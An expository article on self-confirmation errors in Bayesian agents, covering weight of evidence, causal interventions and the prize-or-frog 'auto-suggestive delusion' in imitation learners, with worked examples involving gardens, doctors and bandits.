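# Self-confirmation errors in Bayesian agents that update on their own past choices

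## Background: beliefs, policies and evidence

A Bayesian agent holds its beliefs as probabilities, updates them by Bayes' rule when it receives new evidence, and chooses its actions based on them. It may be a person, a computer program or an idealised reasoner. The agent's own choices become part of the record it learns from. It commits a self-confirmation error when it counts one of those choices as evidence for a hypothesis, even though the choice carried no new information about that hypothesis. Versions of this error appear in decision theory, psychology and machine learning, mostly under other names. Defining it precisely requires some probability theory and a little causal theory.

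### Odds, log-odds and the weight of evidence

Bayes' rule is easiest to use on two rival hypotheses, $H_1$ and $H_2$, and in the language of odds. If exactly one of the two is true, the odds on $H_1$ are its probability divided by that of $H_2$: a probability of 1/2 means odds of 1:1, 2/3 means 2:1, and 9/10 means 9:1. Evidence $E$ changes the odds by multiplying them:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

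The vertical bar means "given". The agent starts with the prior probabilities, $P(H_1)$ and $P(H_2)$, and arrives at the posterior probabilities on the left. The multiplier is the ratio of the two hypotheses' likelihoods, where the likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed evidence under that hypothesis. Only this ratio affects how the odds change, so even a very improbable event leaves them unchanged if it was equally improbable under both hypotheses.

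I. J. Good, a statistician who had used this rule in wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, illustrates it in *Weight of Evidence* with a die that is either fair or loaded. The loaded die shows a six a third of the time. A six multiplies the odds that the die is loaded by 2 (1/3 divided by 1/6), and any other number multiplies them by 4/5 (2/3 divided by 5/6). A gambler who starts with a probability of 1/3 that the die is loaded has odds of 1:2. A six raises the odds to 1:1, and a second six raises them to 2:1. A four then lowers them to 8:5, a probability of 8/13, or about 0.62.

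Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the odds is the log-odds, and Good calls the logarithm of the multiplier the weight of evidence. The posterior log-odds equal the prior log-odds plus the weight of evidence. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and adding one bit doubles the odds. The gambler's two sixes add one bit each, raising the log-odds from −1 to 0 and then to +1, and the four subtracts about 0.32 bits.

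An agent that adds up weights of evidence has to weigh each new piece given the pieces it has already counted, as Good (2003) explains in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*. This makes no difference for throws of a die, since on either hypothesis one throw has no bearing on the next, but it matters a great deal when pieces of evidence overlap. If the second piece just repeats the first, its probability given what the agent already knows is 1 on both hypotheses, so the multiplier is 1 and the weight is zero. Good gives the example of a trial, where the accused is in the dock because somebody suspected him, and the grounds for suspicion overlap with the evidence that the jury is about to hear. A juror who treats his presence in the dock as further evidence against him is using the same evidence twice.

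### The average gain per observation

Some observations separate two hypotheses better than others. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how well they do it: it is the average log-odds that the true hypothesis gains per observation. If the truth gives outcome $x$ the probability $P_1(x)$ and the rival gives it $P_2(x)$, the divergence is

$$D(P_1 \,\|\, P_2) = \sum_x P_1(x) \log \frac{P_1(x)}{P_2(x)}$$

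Suppose a coin is either fair or bent, and that a bent coin lands heads three times in four. Each head adds $\log_2(0.75/0.5) = 0.585$ bits to the log-odds on "bent", and each tail subtracts $1$ bit, because $0.25/0.5$ is a half. If the coin is bent, the log-odds rise by an average of $0.75 \times 0.585 - 0.25 \times 1 = 0.189$ bits per toss. Starting from even odds, a hundred tosses will on average bring them to about 19 bits, which is odds of nearly half a million to one. If the coin is fair, the log-odds on "fair" rise by an average of 0.208 bits per toss, so the measure is not symmetric.

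An average gain of this kind is never negative. In *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, Good credits this result to Turing and adds that the gain is zero only if the experiment has no bearing on the hypothesis. A related result is that the multiplier in favour of a false hypothesis, before taking its logarithm, is exactly 1 on average. For example, when the coin is fair, heads and tails are equally likely and multiply the odds on "bent" by 1.5 and 0.5, which average to 1. Chance can favour a false hypothesis for a while, but its multiplier does not tend to rise as long as the agent uses the right likelihoods.

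But by chance, ten tosses of the bent coin favour "fair" in about 22 cases out of 100. A related theorem of Turing's describes how widely the weight of evidence varies around its average. I. J. Good thought it "perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics", because it shows how easily sound evidence can mislead.

### Policies and histories

The gambler has so far only watched. When an agent also acts, each action in its record is followed by an observation. The history at a given moment is everything in that record up to then. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action, given its beliefs and the history. Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, write a policy as a set of probabilities, one for each possible action given the history. A policy that never randomises gives one action probability 1.

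Suppose the gambler's policy is to bet on six whenever the probability that the die is loaded exceeds 0.6. The prior was 1/3 and the history is six, six, four. Bayes' rule turns these into a present belief of 8/13 and leaves the gambler no latitude about it. The policy turns the belief into a bet on six, and again there is no latitude. In symbols, with $b_t$ for the belief at time $t$, $h_t$ for the history and $\pi$ for the policy,

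$$b_t = \text{Bayes}(\text{prior}, h_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(b_t, h_t)$$

so the action $a_t$ is a function of the prior and the history. Anybody who had the prior, the list of throws and the rule could have announced the bet before the gambler placed it. A policy that randomises needs one more input, such as the toss of a separate coin, but that coin has no connection with the die. The die can influence the bet only through the three throws.

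### What a hypothesis predicts about the world and about an actor

The hypothesis that a die is loaded assigns probabilities to throws, and it can also assign probabilities to what people do. Suppose the die's owner knows whether it is loaded, and bets on six 90% of the time if it is and 30% of the time if it is fair. A bystander who knows these habits can learn about the die by watching the owner bet, without seeing any throws.

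This gives each hypothesis two likelihoods at every step. The action likelihood is the probability that it gives to the action taken, given the history. The observation likelihood is the probability that it gives to what the world returned, given the history and the action. The bystander, who also starts at odds of 1:2, multiplies by both ratios:

| What the bystander sees | Kind of likelihood | If loaded | If fair | Odds on "loaded" afterwards |
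|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner bets on six | Action | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3:2 |
| The die shows a six | Observation | 1/3 | 1/6 | 3:1 |

The bet moved the odds further than the throw did, and if the die is loaded, this will also be true on average over many rounds. The divergence between the two betting habits is then 1.15 bits per bet (provided the owner decides afresh each time), while the divergence between the two dice is 0.12 bits per throw, so the bystander learns nearly ten times as much from a bet as from a throw. Actions can be very strong evidence when the actor knows something the observer does not.

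Ortega and Braun build their agents from two-part hypotheses. Each hypothesis pairs a model that predicts the observations in one possible environment with a policy that would do well there. If an actor knew which environment was real and followed the matching policy, its actions would reveal that environment.

### Screening off and common causes

The owner's bet is evidence about the next throw, although it doesn't affect the die, because the bet and the throw both depend on whether the die is loaded. The standard example of this is a barometer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) takes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A fall in atmospheric pressure lowers the barometer's reading and also brings a storm, so the reading predicts the storm without causing it.

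In this example, pressure is low on one day in five. On low-pressure days, the barometer needle has a 90% chance of dropping and the chance of a storm is 60%. On other days, these chances are 10% and 5%. Over all days, the chance of a storm is 16%. On days when the needle has dropped, the chance that pressure is low rises to 69% and the chance of a storm rises to 43%.

Suppose that someone already knows from the weather service that pressure is low. The chance of a storm is then 60% whether the needle has dropped or has stuck. Pressure screens off the needle from the storm, which means that once one knows that pressure is low ($C$), the needle's drop ($A$) provides no further evidence about a storm ($E$), or $P(E \mid A, C) = P(E \mid C)$. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who coined the term, saw that screening off also occurs along a chain of causes. If a ship's officer copies the barometer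 reading into the log, the entry is evidence about the pressure only for someone who has not already seen the barometer.

A common cause that makes two things correlate in this way is called a confounder, and it does the most harm when it is hidden. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) gives an example in which the confounder acts through a doctor's policy. The doctor prescribes expensive treatments to very ill patients, who have little chance of recovery, and cheap ones to patients in good health. Even if the treatments work equally well, expensive treatments will be correlated with bad outcomes in the records. The patient's condition before treatment affects both the prescription and the outcome, so someone who reads the records without knowing that condition may blame the treatment.

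### Seeing and setting

Someone who pushes the needle down with a finger should not expect a storm. The chance is still 16%, although the needle is now exactly where it stands on days when the chance is 43%. Seeing a low reading and setting one call for different inferences, and ordinary conditional probability has no sign to tell them apart. The computer scientist Judea Pearl supplied one:

$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{needle low}) = 0.43, \qquad P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{needle low})) = 0.16$$

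The rule for working out the second quantity is short. Write the probability of the whole situation as a product in which each thing depends on its causes:

$$P(\text{pressure}) \times P(\text{needle} \mid \text{pressure}) \times P(\text{storm} \mid \text{pressure})$$

When an agent sees the needle drop, it keeps all three factors and applies Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of low pressure. If the agent sets the needle by hand, it removes the middle factor, because the mechanism that factor describes no longer controls the needle. The needle's position then provides no information about the pressure.

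Using the rule requires knowing which way the causes run. If needles drove the weather, pushing one could cause a storm, and the forecast should change. An intervention can still provide evidence after its own factor is struck out, because the agent can learn from the response. Ortega and Braun describe a device with a green and a red light. Each is on half the time, and a hidden mechanism makes one copy the other with probability 3/4, but the observer doesn't know which light drives the other. Seeing both lights on leaves the odds at 1:1, since this has probability 3/8 under either arrangement. But if an experimenter switches the green light on by hand, the probability that the red one then lights up is 3/4 if green drives red and 1/2 if red drives green. Seeing the red light come on therefore moves the odds to 3:2 in favor of green driving red. The whole change comes from the red light,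 because switching on the green one contributes a factor of 1.

An agent can treat an action in either of these ways. It conditions on the action if it keeps the action likelihood in the update, as the bystander did with the owner's bet. It intervenes on the action, written $do(a)$, if it treats the action as set from outside the model and leaves that likelihood out. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, put the two updates next to each other. For a hypothesis $\theta$, an action $a$ and the observation $o$ that follows, and up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, they are

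$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The action likelihood $P(a \mid \theta)$ is the whole difference.

Experimenters face the same choice, usually without noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* separates the outcome of an experiment from the conditions that produced it, and assigns likelihoods only to the outcome. In a drug trial, the dose is one of the conditions. But probability theory lets us ignore the conditions only if they are equally likely under each rival hypothesis. A physician who has read the patient's file may pick a dose that reveals a good deal about the patient. The gambler's bet on six, by contrast, came from a prior, three throws and a rule, all of which the gambler had before betting. What, then, should an agent conclude from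 its own choice?

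## What the error is: reading one's own choice as an informed choice

A doctor thinks her patient has disease H with probability 0.8, and otherwise has a milder illness that calls for a different drug. She treats for whichever illness is more likely. She could first order a test that gives the right answer 70% of the time, whichever illness the patient has. Her odds on H are 4:1. A positive result would multiply them by 7/3, raising the probability of H to 0.90, and a negative result would multiply them by 3/7, lowering it to 0.63. H would still be more likely either way, so she skips the test, prescribes the drug for H and writes "treated for H" in the file.

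At the next appointment she reads her note. Doctors usually have grounds for what they prescribe, so she treats the note as evidence that the patient has H, about as strong as a positive test, and raises her probability of H from 0.80 to 0.90. She prescribes the same drug and writes the same note. At the following appointment she counts the second note as well and raises her probability to 0.96, although nobody has learned anything more about the patient in the meantime.

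Her multiplier of 7/3 would be right for the notes of a colleague who starts at even odds, orders the test and treats whichever illness it indicates. He writes "treated for H" for 70% of the patients who have H and 30% of those who don't, so his note is as strong evidence as the test result. Her own note would have been the same whichever illness the patient had, so its probability is 1 on both hypotheses. The multiplier is therefore 1, and her belief should have stayed at 0.80.

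The test could affect her treatment only if her starting probability was between 30% and 70%. At 60%, for example, a negative result would lower the odds from 3:2 to 9:14, and she would prescribe the other drug. Someone who read the file and knew her habits could work out the test result from the prescription. But she would learn nothing from the prescription, because she has already counted the test result. If she has forgotten the result, the note may be a useful reminder.

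Economists have studied the same effect in groups. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews models in which people decide in turn whether to adopt something, and each person sees a private signal and the earlier decisions. If the signals are 70% accurate and people toss a coin when undecided, two adoptions at the start put the odds in favour of adopting at about 3:1. This outweighs any single contrary signal, so the third person adopts whatever her own signal is. Her decision gives no information to the people after her, and the odds stay at about 3:1 however many of them follow, which is called an information cascade. The paper contrasts this with a setting in which people also see one another's signals. There, decisions add no information from the start, because the signals already contain everything the decisions could reveal.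 An agent that remembers every signal it acted on is in the same position towards its own past choices.

### The prize and the frog

The doctor borrowed her colleague's multiplier by mistake. A program that learns by imitating somebody can have a borrowed multiplier built in, as Ortega and colleagues show with a problem they call prize-or-frog. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. Opening the box with the prize brings a reward of +1, and opening the other brings −1. An expert who always knows where the prize is opens the right box every time, and the program learns a probabilistic model from records of the expert at work. With $\theta$ for the box that holds the prize, $a$ for the box opened and $o$ for the reward, the model has three parts:

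$$P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad P(a \mid \theta) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \theta \\ 0 & \text{if } a \neq \theta \end{cases}, \qquad P(o = +1 \mid \theta, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \theta \\ 0 & \text{if } a \neq \theta \end{cases}$$

This describes the expert perfectly. Suppose the program watches the expert but can't see where the prize is. It predicts that the expert is equally likely to open either box. When the expert opens box 1, the program infers that the prize is there and predicts a reward of +1, and it is right every time.

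Now the program takes the expert's place, and nobody tells it where the prize is. Its model gives each box a probability of 1/2 of being the one the expert would open, so it picks at random, and happens to pick box 1. If it conditions on this action, just as it did when the expert was acting, it gets

$$P(\theta = 1 \mid a = 1) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1}{\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0} = 1$$

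The program is now certain that the prize is in the box it happened to pick, and if it had picked box 2, it would have been equally certain of box 2. It predicts the prize with probability 1, which is an expected reward of +1. If it intervenes on the action instead, the action likelihood drops out:

$$P(\theta = 1 \mid do(a = 1)) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}}{\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

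The predicted probability of the prize is then 1/2 and the expected reward is 0. The program's average reward over many rounds with fresh boxes will also be 0.

In half of those rounds, the conditioning program will find a frog, an event to which it has given a probability of zero. It can't recover by applying Bayes' rule to the frog. It has already ruled out box 2 based on its own action, and the frog rules out box 1, so the formula divides zero by zero. The intervening program has ruled out only box 1, and correctly concludes that the prize is in box 2.

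The joint probabilities show how the program differs from the expert:

| | Prize in box 1 | Prize in box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert opens box 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Expert opens box 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Program opens box 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Program opens box 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The expert and the program each open each box half the time, so counting how often they open each box would not distinguish them. But the expert's choices match the location of the prize, while the program's are independent of it.

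The mistake is more tempting if the program draws a location for the prize at random from its current beliefs, then does what the expert would do if the prize were there. Ortega and colleagues point out that this method, called posterior sampling or Thompson sampling, gives each action the same probability as before. The program now has a reason for opening box 1, because it drew "box 1", but the location it drew has no connection with the location of the prize.

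### The two posteriors side by side

Once the program has acted and seen the reward, its odds on box 1 depend on which of the two updates it uses:

$$\frac{P(\theta = 1 \mid a, o)}{P(\theta = 2 \mid a, o)} = \frac{P(\theta = 1)}{P(\theta = 2)} \times \boxed{\frac{P(a \mid \theta = 1)}{P(a \mid \theta = 2)}} \times \frac{P(o \mid \theta = 1, a)}{P(o \mid \theta = 2, a)}$$

$$\frac{P(\theta = 1 \mid do(a), o)}{P(\theta = 2 \mid do(a), o)} = \frac{P(\theta = 1)}{P(\theta = 2)} \times \frac{P(o \mid \theta = 1, a)}{P(o \mid \theta = 2, a)}$$

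The two updates differ only in the boxed ratio of action likelihoods. The action still affects both through the last factor, because a frog in box 1 is different evidence from a frog in box 2.

The problem doesn't depend on a perfect expert or on boxes that settle the question. Suppose that the expert opens the right box only 90% of the time, and that the right box pays out three times in four and the wrong one once in four. The program opens box 1 and gets nothing:

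| Odds on box 1 being the right one | Conditioning on the action | Intervening on the action |
|---|---|---|
| Before acting | 1:1 | 1:1 |
| After opening box 1 | 9:1 | 1:1 |
| After getting nothing | 3:1 | 1:3 |

The disappointing result divides the odds that box 1 is the right one by three in both columns. The conditioning program had already multiplied its odds by nine, so it ends with a probability of 0.75 for box 1, while the intervening program ends at 0.25. The conditioning program therefore assigns box 1 a higher probability after trying it and failing than it did before choosing it.

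### Whose likelihood belongs in the update

This may make it look as though the program should never apply Bayes' rule to its own actions. In fact, conditioning would do no harm if the program used the right likelihood. Its real policy, $\pi$, picks an action based on its beliefs $b$ and the history $h$. The location of the prize can affect the choice only through past observations, which are already part of the history. So for a given history, the policy gives the action the same probability wherever the prize is:

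$$P(a \mid \theta, h) = \pi(a \mid b, h) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Putting this into Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta \mid a, o, h) = \frac{P(\theta \mid h)\,\pi(a \mid b, h)\,P(o \mid \theta, a, h)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta' \mid h)\,\pi(a \mid b, h)\,P(o \mid \theta', a, h)} = \frac{P(\theta \mid h)\,P(o \mid \theta, a, h)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta' \mid h)\,P(o \mid \theta', a, h)}$$

The policy's factor is the same in every term of the sum, so it cancels, leaving the posterior for $do(a)$. In prize-or-frog, the true action likelihood is 1/2 for both locations.

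The error is to use another actor's likelihood in place of one's own. The $P(a \mid \theta)$ in the learned model describes what someone who knows $\theta$ would do, so it is correct for the expert but wrong once a program that doesn't know $\theta$ chooses the actions. If the program treats its action as an intervention, it gets the right answer without having to work out its own policy.

The cancellation requires the history to include everything that both affected the choice and bears on $\theta$. Suppose a faint smell of frog influences which box the program opens, but the smell never enters its record of observations. Its policy would then slightly favour the prize box, so the action likelihoods would differ and the program could learn something from seeing which box it had opened.

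Ortega and Braun explain the missing factor by saying that an agent can be surprised by what it observes but not by what it has itself chosen, so its past actions get a likelihood of 1. This condition is stronger than the argument needs. A program that picks a box by tossing a coin can't predict its choice, which has a probability of only 1/2. But the coin is just as likely to land heads wherever the prize is, so the likelihood is 1/2 under both hypotheses and cancels, just as a likelihood of 1 would.

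The size of the mistake depends on how much the other actor knew. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) uses the name "auto-suggestive delusion" for inferring a hidden state from an action that is independent of it. The paper measures the delusion by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy of an actor who sees the hidden state $s$ and the action probabilities of a model that does not:

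$$\lambda = D\big(p(a \mid s) \,\|\, p(a)\big)$$

This is 1 bit in prize-or-frog and 0.53 bits for the expert who is right 90% of the time. Averaged over the hidden states, it equals the information about the state that a bystander would gain, on average, by watching the expert act once. The more one could learn from watching an expert, the more false information one gets by mistaking one's own actions for the expert's.

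The false information can even favour one hypothesis over another when both predict the same responses from the world to every action. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) considers two such hypotheses, which differ only in the actions they predict. Suppose the first gives "open the left box" a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.5. An agent that starts at even odds, opens the left box and conditions on having done so moves to odds of 9:5 in favour of the first. Because both hypotheses predict the same responses, observing the world can neither justify this shift nor correct it.

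Many learning algorithms avoid the problem because they have no action likelihood to misuse. Ortega and colleagues explain that in control theory and reinforcement learning (where programs learn from rewards), the model normally covers only the environment. The action selects which distribution of outcomes applies, as the dose does in a drug trial. The problem arises when a single model covers both the actor and the environment, as when a program learns to predict records of an expert's behaviour.

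### The statistician and her simulations

Ortega and Braun first made this point in work published between 2008 and 2010. They arrived at it from data compression in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008). To compress a stream of observations from an unknown source, a program has to learn about the source as it goes, and Bayes' rule is a good way to do that. They wanted to extend this to streams that also contain the program's own actions, but the program produces those actions itself, so it can't learn anything about the source from them. A footnote gives a simple parallel. Someone estimating the average of a bell curve from data can draw extra samples from the estimated curve, but can't use them to improve the estimate.

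The same paper calls inference from one's own actions "logically inconsistent" and cites the philosopher Robert Nozick on the paradoxes it leads to. This goes too far, since an agent that uses its own policy's likelihood can make the inference consistently but will learn nothing from it. The condition for this is already in the paper, which requires the action rules of real agents to depend only on past observations and actions.

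*A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) expands the footnote into a story. A statistician fits a Bayesian model to a data set and then uses the model to simulate more data. She would never update on the simulated data, because they only reflect what she already believes. Then she learns that the next real data set will depend on the simulated data she hands over. She therefore has to keep the simulation on record to interpret the new data, even though the simulation is still not evidence. If $D$ is the original data, $S$ the simulation, $D'$ the new data and $\theta$ the model's parameters, she should keep $P(D' \mid D, S, \theta)$ in her update and leave out $P(S \mid D, \theta)$.

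Suppose the statistician starts at even odds on whether the coin is fair or bent, where the bent coin lands heads three times in four. She simulates a toss, gets heads, and gives that result to the source. The source then tosses the real coin and reports only that the two results match. Since she gave heads, a match has a probability of 3/4 if the coin is bent and 1/2 if it is fair, so the odds on "bent" rise to 3:2. If she had given tails, the same report would have lowered them to 1:2. She therefore needs to remember her simulated result to interpret the report. But if she also counts the simulated head as evidence about the coin, the odds rise to 9:4, and half of the change in her log-odds comes from her own random number generator.

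The diagnosis is still current in research on imitation learning. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) attributes "causal delusion" in programs that learn from recorded demonstrations to hidden variables, citing the 2021 work on prize-or-frog. The remedy it proposes is to learn an interventional policy.

### What changes if the agent sees the prize, or causes it

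Suppose that the boxes are made of glass. The program sees the prize before it acts and opens that box, as the expert would. Conditioning on the action and intervening on it now lead to the same prediction:

$$P(o \mid \theta, a) = P(o \mid \theta, do(a))$$

The program already has the value of $\theta$, so updating on its action cannot distort its belief about $\theta$. In the terms of the barometer example, $\theta$ screens off the action from everything else that depends on $\theta$.

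Observations that nearly reveal the hidden state have almost the same effect, and Ortega and colleagues expect this to limit the damage in many practical settings. For example, suppose a clue has put the odds on box 1 at 99:1, and the program opens box 1 and counts this as the choice of an expert who is right 90% of the time. Its odds rise to 891:1, but the probability only moves from 0.990 to 0.999. Starting from even odds, the same mistake would have moved it from 0.5 to 0.9. The error in log-odds is 3.17 bits in both cases. It does little harm after a sound clue, but if the clue was misleading, the program will need an extra 3.17 bits of contrary evidence to correct its belief.

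The answer also depends on which way the causes run. Suppose that a host waits for the program to pick a box and then slips the prize into that one. The program picks box 1 and becomes certain that the prize is there, and this time it is right to be certain. The location of the prize is now a consequence of the action, so

$$P(\theta = 1 \mid do(a = 1)) = P(\theta = 1 \mid a = 1) = 1$$

The earlier cancellation fails here because it required the location to be settled before the program chose, or at least to be unaffected by the choice.

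If the program picks at random, the host's game produces the same joint probabilities as the expert's. Each of the two combinations in which the opened box holds the prize has probability 1/2, and the others have probability zero. Someone with only a record of opened boxes and prizes, however long, could not tell which determined the other. Yet a program that picks a box itself should expect the prize with probability 1/2 if it is replacing the expert, and with probability 1 if it is playing against the host. In their 2008 paper, Ortega and Braun illustrate this with two causal diagrams that have the same joint distribution but give different probabilities after an intervention. Pearl calls this the problem of causality, and Ortega and Braun suggest that it could also be called the problem of agenthood, since the agent causes the actions.

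An agent that doesn't know what causes what can find out by acting, as in the example of the two lights. Suppose the program assigns probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that somebody hid the prize at random beforehand and 1/2 to the hypothesis that the host will move it to match the program's choice. It should then expect to find the prize with probability 3/4. Picking box 1 leaves the odds between the two hypotheses at 1:1, because the program was equally likely to pick that box under either one. If it then finds the prize, the odds rise to 2:1 in favor of the host, and if it finds a frog, there is no such host.

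## How the error grows or shrinks over repeated choices

A bad prior favors one hypothesis by a fixed amount, whereas the self-confirmation error favors it more with every choice. The doctor who counts her own notes as evidence multiplies her odds on disease H by 7/3 at every appointment, so ten notes raise them from 4:1 to about 19,000:1. If she had merely started out overconfident, at 40:1, her odds would have stayed there until some evidence came in.

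Log-odds show the two effects separately. Write $L_t$ for the log-odds on $H_1$ against $H_2$ after round $t$. An agent that conditions on its own actions computes

$$L_t = L_{t-1} + \underbrace{\log \frac{P(a_t \mid H_1, h_t)}{P(a_t \mid H_2, h_t)}}_{\text{action term}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{P(o_t \mid H_1, h_t, a_t)}{P(o_t \mid H_2, h_t, a_t)}}_{\text{observation term}}$$

The prior enters the log-odds once, as $L_0$. An agent that treats its actions as interventions leaves out the action terms, so the sum of these terms is the whole error in the log-odds of an agent that updates on its own choices. The lasting harm from this error depends on the agent's policy, which determines the actions it takes, and on the observation terms, which on average favour the truth.

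### No feedback, with sampled actions

A gardener knows whether a bed holds thirsty seeds or desert seeds. She waters thirsty seeds on 80% of days and desert seeds on 20%, deciding independently each day. A program that has learned her habits takes over a new bed without knowing which seeds it holds. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to thirsty seeds, and no sprouts will appear for weeks.

Each morning the program predicts what the gardener would do and draws its own action from that prediction. It therefore waters with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. If it then updates on its own action, watering raises its belief in thirsty seeds from 0.6 to 0.857, and leaving the bed dry lowers it to 0.273. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by the probabilities of the two actions (0.56 and 0.44), is exactly 0.6.

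This is no accident of the numbers. Let $p$ be the present belief in $H_1$, $p'$ the belief after the next action, and $m(a)$ the probability with which the agent predicts, and therefore takes, action $a$. Then

$$E[p'] = \sum_a m(a) \times \frac{p\,P(a \mid H_1)}{m(a)} = p \sum_a P(a \mid H_1) = p$$

The program's belief is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is its present value, so the program's actions don't push the belief in either direction on average. But each action multiplies or divides the odds by 4, so the belief can't settle anywhere between 0 and 1. The mathematician Joseph Doob proved that a martingale confined between fixed limits must settle, so this one settles at 0 or at 1. Since its average remains 0.6, the program becomes certain of thirsty seeds with probability 0.6 and certain of desert seeds with probability 0.4, which are its prior probabilities.

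Statisticians use the same effect deliberately. *Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) starts with ten measurements of a quantity whose true value is 2, which give an estimate of 1.84 with a standard deviation of 0.30. A computer then draws an eleventh measurement from its own prediction, updates on it, draws a twelfth, and continues until it has made up a thousand. By then the standard deviation within a run is only 0.03. But each run settles on a different value, and these values are spread as widely as the original uncertainty. The method is designed to produce this spread, with each run giving a random draw from the distribution estimated from the ten real measurements. The gardening program makes one such run and mistakenly treats the result as knowledge about the seeds.

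Suppose the prior was accurate, so that 60% of such beds hold thirsty seeds. The program's final certainty is independent of what the bed holds, so the program is right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Guessing "thirsty" for every bed would have been right 60% of the time. Someone who audited many beds together might miss the error, because the program's average confidence in thirsty seeds would match their actual frequency.

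### No feedback, always following the likeliest hypothesis

Suppose instead that the program picks the more likely hypothesis, without sampling, and does what the gardener would most often do if that hypothesis were true. With a prior of 0.6 on thirsty seeds, it waters. If it then counts the watering as the gardener's choice, it multiplies the odds of thirsty seeds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which makes the case for watering stronger the next day.

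| Waterings so far | Odds on "thirsty" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.857 |
| 2 | 24 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 96 | 0.99 |

The expected belief now rises because no losses offset the gains. The sampling program's belief rose by 0.257 on the 56% of first days when it watered and fell by 0.327 on the other 44%. The maximising program always waters on the first day, so its belief always rises by 0.257. Its update still treats watering as an event with a probability of 0.56, even though the policy makes it certain.

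*Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, a review by Esponda and Pouzo (2026), emphasises that beliefs form a martingale only if the data follow the agent's own predictions. The sampling program meets that condition because it generates the data itself. Its expected belief in thirsty seeds would rise if it watered more than 56% of the time on the first day and fall if it watered less often.

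A program that decides by tossing a fair coin, but still counts each action as the gardener's, never settles on a belief. Each action moves its log-odds up or down by 2 bits with equal probability. Esponda and Pouzo describe the equivalent case of someone who watches a fair coin while considering only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 25% or 75% of the time. The log-odds wander without limit in both directions, so the observer keeps swinging between near-certainty of one false hypothesis and near-certainty of the other.

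Until there is feedback, the maximising program behaves just like a sound one, which would leave out the action terms, keep its belief in thirsty seeds at 0.6 and also water every day. The two diverge when the first shoot comes up. Suppose this happens after ten waterings, and the shoot's appearance is nine times as likely if the seeds are desert seeds. The sound program goes from odds of 3:2 in favour of thirsty seeds to 6:1 against, and stops watering. The maximising program has already reached odds of about 1.6 million to one in favour. The shoot lowers them to about 175,000 to one, so the program keeps watering.

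### A bandit with feedback

Most agents get feedback more often than that. Ortega and colleagues tested the two updates on a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines. The best of its five arms pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A program that models this expert takes over without knowing which arm is best, and it samples its actions from its predictions of what the expert would do.

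At the start every arm has a probability of 0.20 of being the best. Suppose the program pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. For an agent that conditions on the pull,

$$P(\theta = 3 \mid a = 3, \text{no payout}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.25}{0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.75} = 0.33$$

An agent that intervenes drops the factors 0.6 and 0.1 and gets 0.077. As in the version of prize-or-frog with a fallible expert, the conditioning program ends up more confident in its choice after a failure.

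Pulling arm 3 multiplies its odds by 6 relative to any arm the program hasn't pulled, and the failure divides them by 3, for a net factor of 2. A payout would have given a factor of 18. Pulling an arm therefore raises the program's confidence in it whether or not it pays out, and that confidence can fall only when the program pulls a different arm.

Ortega and colleagues print three runs of twenty rounds for each kind of update, with the best arm labelled as arm 1:

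| Update | Different arms tried | Pulls of arm 1 | Last five pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 2 | 0 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Conditioning | 2 | 17 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Conditioning | 4 | 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 5 |
| Intervening | 4 | 14 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Intervening | 5 | 8 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Intervening | 4 | 12 | 1, 4, 1, 1, 1 |

All three intervening runs found the best arm, but only one of the three conditioning runs did. Three runs of each kind are too few to support a firm conclusion. The conditioning runs also vary less than they should under the stated model. The expert departs from the best arm 40% of the time, so even a program certain that arm 3 was best should often have pulled another arm. The first run ends with eighteen pulls of arm 3 in a row, which has a probability of about 1 in 10,000 under that model. The runs may have used a less erratic expert than the one described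 in the text.

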